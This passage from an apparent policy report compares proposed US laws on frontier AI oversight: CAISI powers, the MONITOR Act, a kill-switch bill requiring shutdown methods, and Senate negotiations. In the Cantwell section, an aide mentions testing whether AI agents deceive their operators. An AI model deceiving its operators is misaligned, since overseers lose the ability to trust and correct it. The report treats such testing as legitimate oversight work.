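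CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That power would go far beyond the sample rule, and the same office would both evaluate models and regulate the companies that make them.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would create a licensing system in which advanced models need approval before release and independent organizations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize the administration's current approach. But the bill would make approval a legal requirement, whereas the government only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

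| Proposal | Agency | Who is covered | Duty and access | Consequences | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI | Nobody compelled | Voluntary testing standards | None for developers | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, in NIST | Nobody compelled | Testing by voluntary agreement | None; regulatory power expressly denied | Approved by House Science Committee in June |
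| Great American AI Act | CAISI and Commerce Secretary | Models above 10^26 operations; audits above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports, hire a licensed auditor, open records to it | Up to $1 million per violation per day; audit advice not binding | Discussion draft from June |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Developers above a computing threshold | Join evaluation program, hand over requested materials | No deployment without taking part; at least $1 million a day | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
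| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Set by the federal cybersecurity agency | Keep a working shutdown method | Shutdown orders; up to $2 million or $20 million a day | Introduced in the House in July |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New Commerce under secretary | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | Register, report, hire auditors and open records to them | Emergency suspension by the secretary; up to $1 million per violation per day | In House committees; Trahan has a revised version |
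| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and Commerce Secretary | Frontier developers | Admit government evaluators, meet federal standards | Release can be blocked; civil penalties | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Advanced models | Independent testing and approval before release | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| Cantwell framework | NIST | Frontier models | Continuous government and outside testing, independent audits | Undecided | Principles only |

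### Negotiations in the Senate

In a framework published on 7 October, Cantwell proposed that NIST set safety standards for frontier models and that the government and outside groups test those models continuously. This was a change from earlier in the year, when she cosponsored Young's bill for voluntary standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that government experts might test whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons, while outside testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework could become more than one bill. The aide expected later talks to settle enforcement, possibly with civil or criminal penalties. Until then, it is unclear whether NIST would enforce the standards it wrote.

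The Senate majority leader, John Thune, has been working on a separate bill without Cantwell. In September, negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care might lead companies to test their models to produce that proof, but it would not necessarily give CAISI access to the models.

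A new statute could also reduce the government's power. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

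The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed will lapse, and sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which could return Cantwell to the chair of the Commerce Committee. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in March 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028.
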